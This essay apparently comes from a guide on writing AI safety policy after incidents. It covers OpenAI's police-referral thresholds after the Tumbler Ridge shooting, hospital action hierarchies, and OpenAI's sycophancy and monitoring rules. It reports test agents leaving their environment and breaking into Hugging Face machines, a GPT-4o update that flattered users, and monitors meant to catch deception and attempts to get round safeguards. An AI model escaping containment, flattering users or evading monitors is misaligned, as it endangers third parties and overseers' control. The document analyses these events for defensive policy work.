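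On 3 December a federal judge ordered the release of the shooter's chat logs, with redactions for material such as tactical advice on weapons. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had fought to keep them sealed. If the released logs include the June 2025 conversations, outsiders will be able to judge how close those conversations came to OpenAI's threshold.

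Canadian law did not require AI companies to report threats as of April, according to The Next Web. Bill C-34, introduced later in the year, would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and to have protocols for conversations about suicide or violence. Neither CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) nor Bruno's *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (2026) mentions a duty to tell the police about users. The bill was still in a House of Commons committee on 19 November, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026). OpenAI's new criteria are therefore voluntary, and the company could reverse them.

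OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It gave no figure for any earlier period, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the new criteria have made. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company also did not say which countries received the referrals or how many led to arrests. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including these numbers.

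### The case for a new rule

People who followed a rule once will probably follow it again. If OpenAI's managers applied their criteria correctly in June 2025, other managers who apply the same criteria to similar conversations will probably make the same decision. Disciplining managers or training them further in the same criteria wouldn't prevent this. The argument doesn't depend on anyone having been careless, so it suits the cases that compliance reviewers close.

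A written rule can also change who wins a disagreement. The employees who wanted to call the police had only their own judgement to set against that of more senior people. If a rule had required a referral in such cases, they could have asked the managers to follow it.

Bruno, a cybersecurity specialist, adds that a published rule at least gives outsiders something to criticise. When a company keeps its threshold private, they can't tell whether the system works or complain that the threshold is in the wrong place.

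Opponents can reply that deciding not to call the police usually does no harm and is often right, because most people who write about violence never commit any. The June decision may have been sensible even though a terrible event followed. If so, a rule that reverses it will mostly affect people who were never going to hurt anyone.

Supporters reply that a family can usually recover from a needless police visit but not from a death, so a company should accept many unnecessary referrals to prevent one killing. I think that is right, but it leaves open how many is too many.

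### The case against a new rule

A single striking event is weak evidence about a threshold, because almost any threshold looks too high if you look only at the disaster. Reviewers at OpenAI know about the banned account whose owner later killed eight people. To judge whether the threshold was too high, they also need to know about the accounts with similar conversations whose owners harmed no one.

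But one event can disprove an assumption, even if it can't establish a rate. O'Leary's explanation suggests that in June 2025 reviewers were looking for a plan, with details such as a target and a time. One killer who revealed no plan would be enough to show that reviewers can't safely assume a dangerous user will reveal one, though not how far to relax that criterion.

Rules also accumulate, because each new one seems to add little work and few organisations remove old rules as fast as they add new ones. Staff end up with more criteria than they can apply well. A developer can avoid some of this by rewriting an existing rule instead of adding another, as OpenAI did.

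A new rule can also take away reviewers' discretion. If a company required staff to refer anyone who describes a shooting on three separate days, the rule would cover crime novelists but miss someone who announces a real attack once. An experienced reviewer would do better in both cases. This objection applies less to OpenAI's revision, which gives reviewers more discretion. But the revision also gives managers more discretion, and The Next Web notes that leaders can still overrule staff, as they did under the old policy.

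The most serious objection is that a hurried rule may harm people. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that Canada's justice minister threatened legislation unless OpenAI changed its approach, and that the country's AI minister said after the letter that he had still not seen a detailed plan. This pressure gives a company good reason to refer more people to the police. It will face lawsuits and criticism from ministers if it misses a killer, but the public may never hear about it if the company sends police to a harmless teenager's home.

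Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, warned in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that lower, mandatory reporting standards could harm privacy. He compared them to asking Google to monitor emails and report what it finds. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, said that requiring companies to share information with the police would increase existing concerns about how much sensitive information these companies hold.

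Rijo describes a Brazilian case that shows what may be at stake for a user. OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer who had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI told the Brazilian authorities, who held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man wrote, without ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI linked to a report of this case to support its claim that referrals are disrupting violent plots. The referral may have saved the boy's life or put an innocent man in jail for nearly two months, but the public facts don't yet support either conclusion.

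Defenders of a lower threshold can point out that OpenAI already scans conversations and that its staff had already read this one. Geist's comparison with email therefore applies better to a law requiring companies to start monitoring than to OpenAI's decision about a conversation it has read. The additional loss of privacy begins when the company contacts the police. The company can reduce that loss, but not eliminate it, by having specialists review each case and by sending the chatbot's replies along with the user's words. Some people with violent thoughts may also stop discussing them with a chatbot that could have directed them to help, and a count of referrals doesn't measure that.

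### A test in five questions

Neither side's arguments apply equally well to every incident. Reviewers can use the following five questions to find out which ones apply to theirs.

| Question | A new rule makes sense if | Otherwise, consider |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Would a careful person with the same information act the same way again? | Yes, because the existing rules point that way | Coaching, or a compliance review if someone was reckless |
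| 2. Is this a class of cases? | Similar cases have occurred or are likely to | Recording the event and watching for another |
| 3. Could a rule separate that class using facts known at the time? | Staff could have seen the relevant facts before the harm | Better detection, or research into warning signs |
| 4. Would a design change or better judgement do more? | No, or the rule would still add something important | Making that change first |
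| 5. What would the rule cost? | The likely benefit justifies the burden on everyone it affects | A narrower rule, or none |

A clear "no" to any of the first three questions is enough to reject the proposed rule. If careful people would not act the same way again, the existing rules probably aren't the problem. If the event belongs to no wider class, a rule would have nothing to apply to. If nobody could have recognised the class beforehand, staff couldn't follow the rule.

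The last two questions involve trade-offs. Reviewers should count harm to outsiders as well as to the company, since a developer may barely notice the harm when police visit somebody else's home. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights, describes three faults that can make a law restricting liberty unconstitutional. The law may have no rational connection to its purpose, catch conduct unrelated to that purpose, or have effects far too severe for it. These standards bind governments rather than companies, but reviewers could usefully check a draft rule for the same faults.

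### Applying the test to Tumbler Ridge

The answer to the first question is probably yes. OpenAI's staff had the same information in June 2025 and disagreed about it. A careful manager who applied the criteria strictly could well have refused a referral again. The shooting came almost eight months later, so even someone who foresaw it might have hesitated to call the danger imminent.

Reviewers should use only the June conversations to judge whether the managers made a reasonable decision that month. The most disturbing exchanges that Mother Jones dates come from September to December 2025, after the ban, and OpenAI has said that it didn't know about the second account at the time. Those exchanges are evidence about how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, but not about the managers' decision. Hindsight bias will make it hard for anyone who reads both sets together to judge them separately.

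The case belongs to a class in which users seem dangerous to trained reviewers but never state a plan. The revised criteria describe this class, and OpenAI began work on them before the shooting, which suggests that it had already noticed the problem. The Q3 referrals are weaker evidence, because some of those users may have stated detailed plans, which the old criteria would also have caught.

It is much less certain that a rule can separate this class of cases from harmless ones. OpenAI says that its revised criteria would catch this account, but so would a rule to refer every user it bans for violence. The criteria should also be judged by how many harmless users they would catch, which OpenAI could measure by running them on old cases. It should also put the June conversations through the blind sorting test described earlier, since the people who wrote "we would refer" already knew the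 outcome.

For comparison, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the main US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, and a reviewer can usually recognise an illegal image from the image itself. But a reviewer who reads a violent conversation has to predict what its author will do, and it is much harder to write a rule for that.

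The word "imminent" is also a problem, because OpenAI kept it in the threshold while saying it would now refer an account whose owner did not attack for almost eight months. A manager who applies the current wording strictly could again refuse to refer such an account. If the company wants to refer users whose danger builds slowly, it should say so, and perhaps send those cases to specialists in threat assessment rather than treat them as emergencies.

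A design change might well have done more than a referral. If OpenAI had recognised Van Rootselaar when she returned, it could have closed the second account within days. It would also have known that a user it had banned for violence was still discussing weapons, which might have met even the old threshold. O'Leary promised better detection of repeat offenders. In October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which a user seems fixated on seriously harming someone, and that the company might then temporarily suspend the account. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, adds that since July, OpenAI has alerted parents when it closes their child's account over violence, but only if they have linked their account to the child's. This alert gives the company an option between doing nothing and calling the police.

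The model's answers could also improve. A report by the think tank Tech Against Terrorism found that ChatGPT refused 48% of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, compared with 80% for other models, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, a summary of evidence to a British public inquiry. Better refusals protect people even when no reviewer sees the conversation. But a determined user may still find the information elsewhere, and a refusal doesn't alert anyone that she needs attention.

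Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the shooting, though the province claims in its lawsuit that a single telephone call could have. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported that police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over concerns about her mental health and had sometimes detained her for assessment. They had also once seized guns from the home, which were returned after a court petition. A warning from OpenAI might have persuaded officers to look at her again, or they might have treated it as one more mental health call. A coroner's inquest could establish which was more likely, but the police investigation is still open, according to Narcity's *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details*.

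The downsides of the new criteria are unknown because OpenAI has not published what happened after its referrals. It should report how many referrals led police to find a real danger, how many the police closed without action, and how many involved force or detention.

On this evidence, OpenAI was right to stop expecting dangerous users to reveal a plan. It should treat the rest of the revision as provisional until it has tested the criteria on old cases and assessed the downsides. The strongest case is for better detection of returning users, which would help at any referral threshold.

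A second rule passes the test with much less loss of privacy. If two trained reviewers recommend a referral and a manager refuses, a threat-assessment specialist outside that manager's team should read the conversation within a day. The staff disagreement that would trigger this rule was known in June 2025. The specialist would see only conversations that several employees had already read, and the police would hear about a user only if the specialist agreed. The rule would have kept managers from making the decision alone, though it might not have led to a call to the police.

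### A case that needs no new rule

Suppose a company sells an AI writing assistant. Its monitor flags a chapter in which a woman plans to poison her neighbour, and a reviewer opens the account. The reviewer finds 40 earlier chapters, notes from an editor and a discussion of the book's ending. Under the company's rules, reviewers close alerts about fiction unless something suggests a real plan. She finds no sign of one and closes the alert.

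Three months later the author argues with his own neighbour over a parking space, drives at him and breaks his leg. A newspaper discovers the novel and reports that an AI company ignored a murder plot. The fictional neighbour shares a first name with the real one. Executives want a rule by Friday requiring the company to report every story about killing a neighbour to the police.

A careful reviewer would close the alert again. In a blind sorting test, ten colleagues see it among 50 other alerts, and all ten close it. It is one of about 3,000 alerts for violent fiction that the company receives each month.

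The proposed rule fails on the third question. Nothing in the book pointed to a car, a parking space or a real dispute. The reviewer had no reason to check the neighbour's name, although an executive suggests she could have. A rule requiring such checks would mean investigating the private lives of thousands of writers, and most matches would be coincidences, because many people share a first name.

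The answers to the remaining questions don't justify the rule either. Refusing to help with crime fiction would not have stopped a man who attacked with his car, and a more skilled reviewer would have found no further evidence. The rule would burden writers, some of whom would have to explain their plots to the police. The company should not write the rule, even though the newspaper will probably accuse it of doing nothing.

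The answer could be different if the author had told the assistant that his writing was practice for something he meant to do. The reviewer would have had a fact that distinguished him from other novelists, and her failure to act on it would have raised a question about her judgement, or about a rule requiring her to ignore such remarks in fiction.

### Why a new rule should not apply to earlier conduct

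A compliance review should judge the managers who decided in June 2025 by the rules and duties that applied at the time. They could not have followed criteria that OpenAI had not yet adopted, even though a better rule makes it easy to condemn earlier decisions. If the review applies later rules, staff will conclude that following the rules doesn't protect them, and the company will learn that each improvement turns more past decisions into violations. Both will have less reason to support the next change.

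O'Leary's sentence about referring the account today is an example of how this happens. BetaKit presented it as an admission that OpenAI would have reported the shooter "in hindsight". But O'Leary was describing what staff would do under criteria that had changed since June, and did not say in the letter that the managers had misapplied the earlier criteria.

American courts apply a related principle. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, plaintiffs can't prove negligence by citing a safety measure that the defendant took after an injury, though they can cite it for some other purposes, such as proving that the measure was feasible if the defendant denies it. The rule exists partly so that defendants won't put off repairs for fear of losing a lawsuit. It covers only measures taken after the injury, so the dates of OpenAI's changes could matter in the California cases. If the company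 loosened its criteria before 10 February 2026, plaintiffs might use the change to argue that it already knew the old criteria were inadequate.

People are still responsible for duties they already had, even if a new rule doesn't apply to their earlier conduct. A company's own threshold doesn't determine its legal duties, so a court could decide that OpenAI owed people in Tumbler Ridge a duty of care in June 2025 even if its managers followed every internal policy.

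A developer that loosens its referral criteria should also apply them to accounts it has already banned, because some of those users may still be dangerous. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had kept the June conversations, so if the revised criteria took effect before the shooting, staff could have found the account again in time to warn the police. O'Leary's letter does not mention a recheck. Developers should recheck the most recent and most serious cases first, and act promptly on anything they find without blaming whoever closed the file.

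### Recording a decision to change nothing

A company that decides against a new rule should write down why. Otherwise nobody will be able to tell later whether the company rejected the rule or never considered it, and the next team to face a similar event will have to start over. The record can fit on a page and should include the rule that reviewers considered, the evidence for and against it, who made the decision, and which facts would justify reopening the question.

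For the novelist, the company might write that it rejected compulsory referral of violent fiction because nothing the reviewer could see distinguished this author from thousands of others, and attach the results of the sorting exercise. It would reopen the question if a second author attacked someone after writing about a similar attack, or if researchers found a warning sign that reviewers could recognise in fiction. It would set a date, perhaps a year ahead, for someone outside the original review to check whether either had happened.

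The same practice helps with individual decisions. OpenAI has published only a brief explanation of why its managers refused a referral in June 2025. The Next Web supposed that executives weighed the legal and reputational risks of reporting, while the mother of the injured girl asked whether they were protecting profits. The managers may have been thinking mainly about privacy, or about earlier referrals that had gone badly. A dated note of their reasons could have confirmed or refuted these explanations, at least for investigators.

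Company lawyers may object that plaintiffs can demand such notes, as the Tumbler Ridge witnesses are now doing. They are right that a note with poor reasons in it could be expensive. But plaintiffs can also question the people who made the decision, whose memories will be less reliable by then and easier to portray as excuses. Managers may also think harder before refusing a referral if they might have to show the note to a stranger.

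## Turning a finding into a policy

A finding explains why something went wrong without specifying what staff should do differently, and it can support several changes. In the invented email fraud, reviewers found that the company's monitor checked each message separately and so missed 2,000 nearly identical emails to strangers. The company could respond by lowering the alert threshold, improving the monitor, limiting how many strangers a new customer can email, or sending staff a reminder, which would be the easiest to write but probably the least effective.

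### Six steps from finding to rule

1. Name the hazard. Reviewers should describe what could hurt people rather than what somebody failed to do. "The reviewer left the alert in the queue" leads to a reminder. "A new customer can email thousands of strangers before anyone reads an alert" leads to several possible controls. The description should also be a little wider than the incident, because the next fraudster may pose as the tax office instead of a bank.

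2. Choose the strongest workable control. Here it is probably the limit on new customers. If the software held a new account's messages after the first 200 strangers, it would have stopped most of the fraudster's emails whatever score the monitor gave them.

3. Decide which kind of policy it belongs in. The limit itself is a product setting, but what staff do with held messages belongs in the enforcement rules. Launch policy could require a similar limit on any future tool that contacts outsiders. A line in the model's behaviour policy against helping fraudsters would add little, since each email looked fairly harmless on its own.

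4. Write it, with a threshold, an owner and an exception process.

5. Back-test it. The company runs the limit over last year's accounts and counts the frauds it would have stopped and the honest customers it would have held up. A florist announcing a new shop may email 500 strangers too.

6. Set a date to reconsider it, and write down the assumptions behind it. In the fraud case, nobody had revisited a threshold that an engineer chose for a team of three. If he had written "80, because three people can read this many alerts", someone might have noticed when the team tripled.

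The fourth step causes the most trouble, because a draft can sound firm and still leave staff guessing.

| Part of the rule | Vague draft | Usable draft |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "Escalate suspicious bulk email promptly" | When a new account has emailed 200 strangers in a day, the software holds the rest, and the reviewer on duty reads ten of the messages within four hours |
| Owner | "The safety team" | The head of enforcement, who can change the limit and hire reviewers |
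| Exception | "At a manager's discretion" | The reviewer on duty can lift the limit for seven days if the customer shows that the recipients signed up, and records why |

An exception process has to work whenever staff need it. In the fraud case, the only manager who could approve an exception had gone home. The owner should also count the exceptions, because if reviewers lift the limit for half of all new customers, the limit is wrong.

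Drafters must also decide how detailed each rule should be. *Safety regulation*, by Hale, Borys and Adams, distinguishes rules that set a goal, rules that prescribe a process for managing risk, and rules that prescribe an action. For an AI developer, "agents must not leave the test environment" sets a goal, "assess the risks before restarting a test" prescribes a process, and "disconnect the test within 30 minutes" prescribes an action. Action rules are easy to check, but a company needs more of them to cover the same situations, and each one has more exceptions. They suit emergencies, when people have little time to decide. An engineer designing a new test environment has time to think and may face a problem nobody has foreseen, so a goal and a process will usually help her more.

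### Medicine's action hierarchy

In 2015 the National Patient Safety Foundation, an American nonprofit, published *RCA2*, a guide for hospitals on investigating harm to patients and acting on the findings. The title stands for "root cause analysis and action", and the second A is a reminder that an analysis is a waste of time if nobody acts on it. The guide ranks corrective actions by how little they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. The US Department of Veterans Affairs developed this ranking, called the action hierarchy, in 2001 from one that other industries had used for decades to protect workers.

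| Strength | Examples from hospitals | Similar steps for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Tubes that fit only the correct connector; fewer steps in a process; one model of drug pump throughout the hospital | Keeping an agent off the live database; release software that won't ship a model until it has passed a test |
| Intermediate | Two nurses who calculate a dose independently; more staff at busy times; checklists; software alerts | Two reviewers who judge an account without seeing each other's answers; a checklist for restarting a test |
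| Weaker | A colleague who checks a calculation; warning labels; training; a new policy | A reminder to take testers seriously; a written rule that nothing enforces |

A new policy is in the bottom row of this ranking, so reviewers who respond to an incident with only a new rule have chosen one of the weakest options available. The National Patient Safety Foundation accepts that hospitals often need training and policies to make clear what they expect of staff. But it doubts that these will be enough alone, and asks for at least one stronger or intermediate action from every review.

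Small differences in design can move an action up the hierarchy. Having two nurses do a calculation separately ranks above having one check the other's arithmetic, because the checker may see the answer she expects. An AI developer that wants a second opinion on a dangerous account should therefore hide the first reviewer's conclusion from the second.

The ranking doesn't transfer perfectly to AI. Training is a weak action for hospital staff because people forget and leave. Training a model changes every copy at once and isn't lost to staff turnover, though the change may fail in unfamiliar situations or disappear from the next model. An instruction to a model resembles a warning label, and in Anthropic's reruns a reminder became much less effective when it came a few turns too early. But in OpenAI's tests, standing instructions and surrounding software together made attacks far rarer. Developers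 can measure such effects before relying on them, so they should use the hierarchy to decide what to try first and follow the test results when the two conflict.

Reviewers also need permission to propose expensive controls. The National Patient Safety Foundation tells reviewers to recommend the most effective actions they can think of and let senior leaders decide whether the benefit justifies the cost. A leader who refuses an action has to record the reason and share it with the reviewers so they can look for a substitute.

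### What hospital reviewers chose

Hospitals often settle for less. Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, studied 302 reviews that a large teaching hospital in New York State carried out between 2001 and 2008. Only 106 of the reviews proposed any solutions. They proposed 499 between them, and the most common types, along with some rarer ones, were as follows. (The paper's abstract gives a total of 731, but the percentages match 499.)

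| Type of solution | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 100 | 20.0% |
| Changing a process | 98 | 19.6% |
| Reinforcing an existing policy | 76 | 15.2% |
| Changing a policy | 44 | 8.8% |
| Counselling | 34 | 6.8% |
| Changing the physical environment | 24 | 4.8% |
| Changing an IT system | 23 | 4.6% |

Training, policy reinforcement and counselling, which mostly rely on people doing better within the same system, made up 42% of the total. After surgeons left a sponge inside one patient, the reviewers concluded that the hospital's counting policy was effective "as written despite this occurrence". They blamed human error and proposed emphasising the policy again at staff meetings. Twenty-five of the 302 reviews concerned objects left inside patients, and these events continued throughout the eight years.

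The hospital also let reviewers label a case "standard of care met, no action needed", so a finding of compliance could end the safety review.

Kellogg and colleagues suggest that events recurred because the solutions were weak. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison hospital, and some events would have recurred whatever the reviewers proposed. The study also covers only one hospital, and its data are nearly two decades old.

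An Australian study found a similar pattern. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) classified the recommendations from 300 investigations of serious harm at 56 health services. It rated 6% of the classifications strong, 51% medium and 43% weak. The medium group included 250 recommendations to review or improve an existing policy or guideline. The American ranking of new policies suggests that these might count as weak, which would raise the weak share to about 62%.

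Independent investigators don't necessarily recommend stronger actions. In *From safety science to operational reality*, Peerally, Sutton and colleagues (2026) examined 39 recommendations by England's national patient safety investigator and rated 36 weak, three intermediate and none strong. This may be partly because the investigator addresses national bodies, which might be expected to write policies and leave the engineering to hospitals. But its staff also said they had softened some recommendations after the recipients called them unachievable. An AI developer can guard against such softening by keeping the reviewers' original proposal on file alongside whatever it adopts.

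There is less evidence that strong actions prevent more harm than the hierarchy's long use might suggest. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a 2023 review of research on hospital investigations, found no study with comprehensive data on whether incidents recurred. In one study it covers, local managers rated the effect of 277 completed actions, and called 84% of them "better" or "much better" and none "worse". But managers are probably lenient when they rate changes in their own departments. The case for the hierarchy therefore depends mainly on engineering experience and on the reasonable idea that a physical safeguard, such as a plug that can't fit the wrong socket, will keep working after people have forgotten their training.

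### OpenAI's promises after the sycophancy release

OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite the unease of some expert testers, because test scores were good and a trial with users had gone well. The trial was poor evidence against the testers' concerns because it measured whether people liked the model's answers, and people often like flattery. One of the changes in the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The same kind of user approval had therefore helped cause the sycophancy and convince OpenAI that the model was ready.

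OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to that process and listed six wider changes.

| OpenAI's change | What staff would still need to know |
|---|---|
| Approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and block a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality | Who approves it, and how much evidence is enough to block it |
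| Sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model before launch | Which launches need one |
| Give more weight to hands-on testing | What happens when testers and figures disagree |
| Improve automated tests and user trials | Which faults the tests must be able to detect |
| Test more thoroughly whether models follow the company's published principles | What counts as a pass |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Who writes the explanation, and by when |

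The first change matters most because it lets staff stop a launch based on a tester's judgement. Previously, the company used even its tests for deception and false statements mostly to track progress.

Outsiders can't easily tell what became of these changes. OpenAI's post gives no named owner, deadline or measure for any of the six, so readers have nothing to compare later launches with. Mentions of goblins spread through ChatGPT's answers after a later launch, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI followed through on the changes, because a careful reviewer might have noticed the habit and reasonably let it through. A record of each launch decision would be better evidence, especially if it included the concerns testers raised and any launch the company delayed because of them.

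The first promise needs a threshold to become a usable rule. For example, the company could delay a launch if two expert testers independently report the same concern, until someone outside the launch team has designed and run a test for it. The head of model behaviour would be responsible for the rule. The company could release an urgent security fix without waiting, provided that it reviews the model's behaviour within a week.

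OpenAI could test this version of the rule against the five major updates to GPT-4o it had released in about a year. If two testers had shared a concern before every update, the rule would have delayed them all, and staff would soon treat it as a formality. If two testers had shared a concern only before the April release, the rule would look promising, though five launches are too few to prove much. The company could then strengthen the rule by building it into the release software, so that nobody can ship a model while a shared concern is unresolved.

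### The 30-minute rule

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI adopted a rule with a much clearer threshold. It was extending its use of automated monitors that check a model's reasoning and actions for problems such as deception or attempts to get round safeguards. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, now page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects those staff to pause the activity if they "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive".

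The new rule shifts the burden of proof to anyone who wants to continue a test, who must now show that the alert is false. When an alert on 27 June led responders to agents moving through OpenAI's network, on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop, so anyone who wanted to stop it would have had to show why. The change matters most when nobody knows what is going on, which is common in the first half hour. In that case, the test should now pause instead of continuing.

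Pausing in response to an alert is worthwhile when p × H is greater than C, where p is the probability that the alert is real, H is the harm that a pause would prevent if it is, and C is the cost of pausing. Equivalently, p must be greater than C ÷ H. If a pause costs $50,000 in lost time and would prevent a $10 million break-in (both figures are invented), staff should pause whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 0.5%. A responder who is 95% sure that the alert is false should still pause, because the remaining 5% is ten times the break-even point. If the pause would prevent only half of the harm, the break-even point rises to 1%, and the responder should still pause.

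However, the rule might not have changed the decision on 27 June. That alert came from a conventional security tool, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would now class it as severe. It also wasn't false, since the agents were probing the network. If staff may dismiss an alert because it came from a hacking test, they could make the same decision again without breaking the new rule. OpenAI could close this gap by defining an alert as false only if the activity did not happen or someone had specifically authorised it beforehand.

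Speed is less of a problem. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something, so a pause might come an hour after detection. In July the agents took almost 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines. A pause an hour after detection would have been soon enough then, but could be too late with faster agents.

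OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. A back-test should also count how many harmless runs would have paged the team, but OpenAI doesn't give that figure alongside the claim. People will probably keep pausing tests if they get two false pages a month, but if they get two a night, they will become very quick to dismiss alerts as conclusively false. Someone who wasn't on call should therefore recheck a sample of the dismissals.

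As written, the rule depends on tired people choosing to interrupt their colleagues' work, which puts it low in the action hierarchy. OpenAI was also working on software to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page, and on tools to halt every test of a given type across the company. Automatic shutdown is a much stronger control because it works even if nobody responds. It needs an exception for when stopping a run would destroy evidence. Staff could then cut the run's connections and keep its contents.

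OpenAI is also adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing incident response plan. When OpenAI published its report, it described most of this as work still to come. The procedure has four parts:

- severity levels that determine when staff must escalate a problem, covering signs such as unauthorised coordination between agents;
- a route for passing on concerns, whether a monitor or an employee noticed them;
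- a list of the teams that must take part in the response;
- clear authority over major decisions, including who can pause a test, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

The first two parts address the warnings in May and June that didn't reach the leaders responsible for incident response. The authority to approve a restart may be as important as the 30-minute rule, since the break-in happened after staff had stopped to make repairs and then resumed testing. A company with a strict rule for pausing but none for restarting may only delay the harm. A restart rule could require a written explanation of the alert and approval from someone who doesn't need the test results.

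### Back-testing a lower threshold for calling the police

A pause inconveniences the developer, but a mistaken call to the police can harm a user who did nothing wrong. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI came under pressure to refer more users to the police. The following invented figures show what a developer could learn by applying a looser referral rule to past cases.

Suppose staff have reviewed 10,000 accounts for violent content, and 20 of them belong to dangerous people. Under the old rule, staff refer 100 accounts to the police, including 5 of those 20. Under the new rule, they refer 1,500, including 15 of the 20.

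| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts referred | 100 | 1,500 |
| Dangerous accounts referred | 5 | 15 |
| Dangerous accounts missed | 15 | 5 |
| Mistaken referrals | 100 − 5 = 95 | 1,500 − 15 = 1,485 |
| Precision | 5 ÷ 100 = 5% | 15 ÷ 1,500 = 1% |
| Recall | 5 ÷ 20 = 25% | 15 ÷ 20 = 75% |

Precision is the share of referrals that are correct, and recall is the share of dangerous accounts that staff refer. The new rule triples recall but cuts precision to a fifth of its previous level. Staff refer 10 more dangerous accounts, but they also make 1,485 − 95 = 1,390 more mistaken referrals, or 139 for each additional dangerous account.

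The rule finds three times as many dangerous people, but 99% of its referrals are wrong, so supporters and critics could each honestly quote a figure that helps their case. Overall accuracy is a worse guide than either figure, because if staff never called the police, they would be right about 99.8% of the accounts but find none of the dangerous people.

The precision is low mainly because only one account in 500 is dangerous, so even a good rule will produce mostly mistaken referrals. If staff referred 1,500 accounts at random, they would expect three to be dangerous. The new rule finds five times as many.

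Whether 139 mistakes is too many depends on what happens after a referral. If police prevent an attack in two of the ten extra cases, the company makes 695 mistaken referrals for each attack prevented. That could be acceptable if most of those referrals end with an officer reading a file, but much less so if many end with armed police going to someone's home. A developer can't judge this without records of what the police did.

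The company may also find a better rule through the back-test. Suppose that threat-assessment specialists read all 1,500 accounts and refer 300, including 12 of the dangerous ones. Precision is then 4% and recall 60%. Compared with the old rule, the company finds seven more dangerous people and makes 193 more mistaken referrals, or about 28 for each additional dangerous person. At half an hour per account, the specialists need 750 hours. Most of the burden of this improvement is the company's staff time, whereas under the looser rule it falls on users and the police.

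A real back-test would give less certain results. With only 20 dangerous accounts, a measured recall of 75% could mean a true recall anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The company also won't know about every dangerous user. It will know about people who attacked someone and were caught, but not about those who planned an attack and gave up, and it may never learn about an attack in another country. It also can't test the rule on accounts that its monitor never flagged for review.

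A rule written after studying the 20 dangerous accounts will fit those accounts better than future ones. Drafters should write it using older cases and test it on newer ones they haven't read. The people who apply it to the newer cases should work blind, as in the sorting test described earlier.

### Rules that pile up and drift

Even a rule that passes its back-test adds to the number of rules staff have to follow. Safety researchers use the term "safety clutter" for procedures, paperwork and roles that exist in the name of safety but don't make the work safer. Clutter takes time from useful precautions and teaches people to treat safety procedures as a formality. It builds up when two teams demand the same check, when people apply a rule for dangerous work to safe work, or when a rule prescribes more detail than safety requires. An AI developer could produce all three kinds after a single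 break-in by asking both security and safety staff to approve every restart, applying the 30-minute rule to a model that can only summarise text, and prescribing the exact wording of the incident form.

Incidents in which nobody broke a rule are especially likely to add clutter. Hale and colleagues observe that investigators often blame such accidents on gaps in the rules, and rule-makers then tend to ban the specific behaviour involved, usually with a detailed action rule. They were writing for the Mercatus Center, an American research group that favours markets over regulation, but the safety profession has noticed the same pattern. The AIHS, Australia's professional body for workplace safety, reports in *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) that companies find it easy to add requirements after an incident and hard to remove them.

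The construction research also found habits based on false assumptions, such as treating a site's overall injury rate as a reliable guide to the risk of serious injury. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it treated users' approval as a sign that GPT-4o was behaving well. Other construction rules were out of date. One safety coordinator said of a policy, "It is still there, but it does not match what we actually do now."

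When people stop following a rule like this, managers should find out why before they decide whether to enforce it or change it. *Working to rule or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) contrasts two views of the problem. On one view, experts write the rules and violations are bad behaviour to suppress. On the other, skilled workers constantly adapt rules to situations that the rule-writers didn't foresee. Each view can be right in some cases. Managers should treat a responder who ignores the 30-minute rule because she wants to sleep differently from one who ignores it because the monitor pages her whenever a model opens a certain harmless file.

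Hale and Borys propose centring the whole system on monitoring and adapting existing rules, with regular discussion between the people who follow the rules and their supervisors. In their framework, managers look at how people use a rule and whether it works, then enforce it if it is good and redesign or scrap it if it isn't. New rules are tested and approved before anyone has to follow them. Hale and Borys offered the framework for testing in the field, so it is sensible but unproven.

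A developer can ask anyone who proposes a rule to name the existing rules it would replace. If four incidents have produced four approvals for restarting a test, the company can merge them into one approval with one owner. It can also back-test the removal of a rule by counting the problems in old cases that no other rule would have caught. If the count is zero and following the rule takes many hours, the rule is a good candidate for removal.

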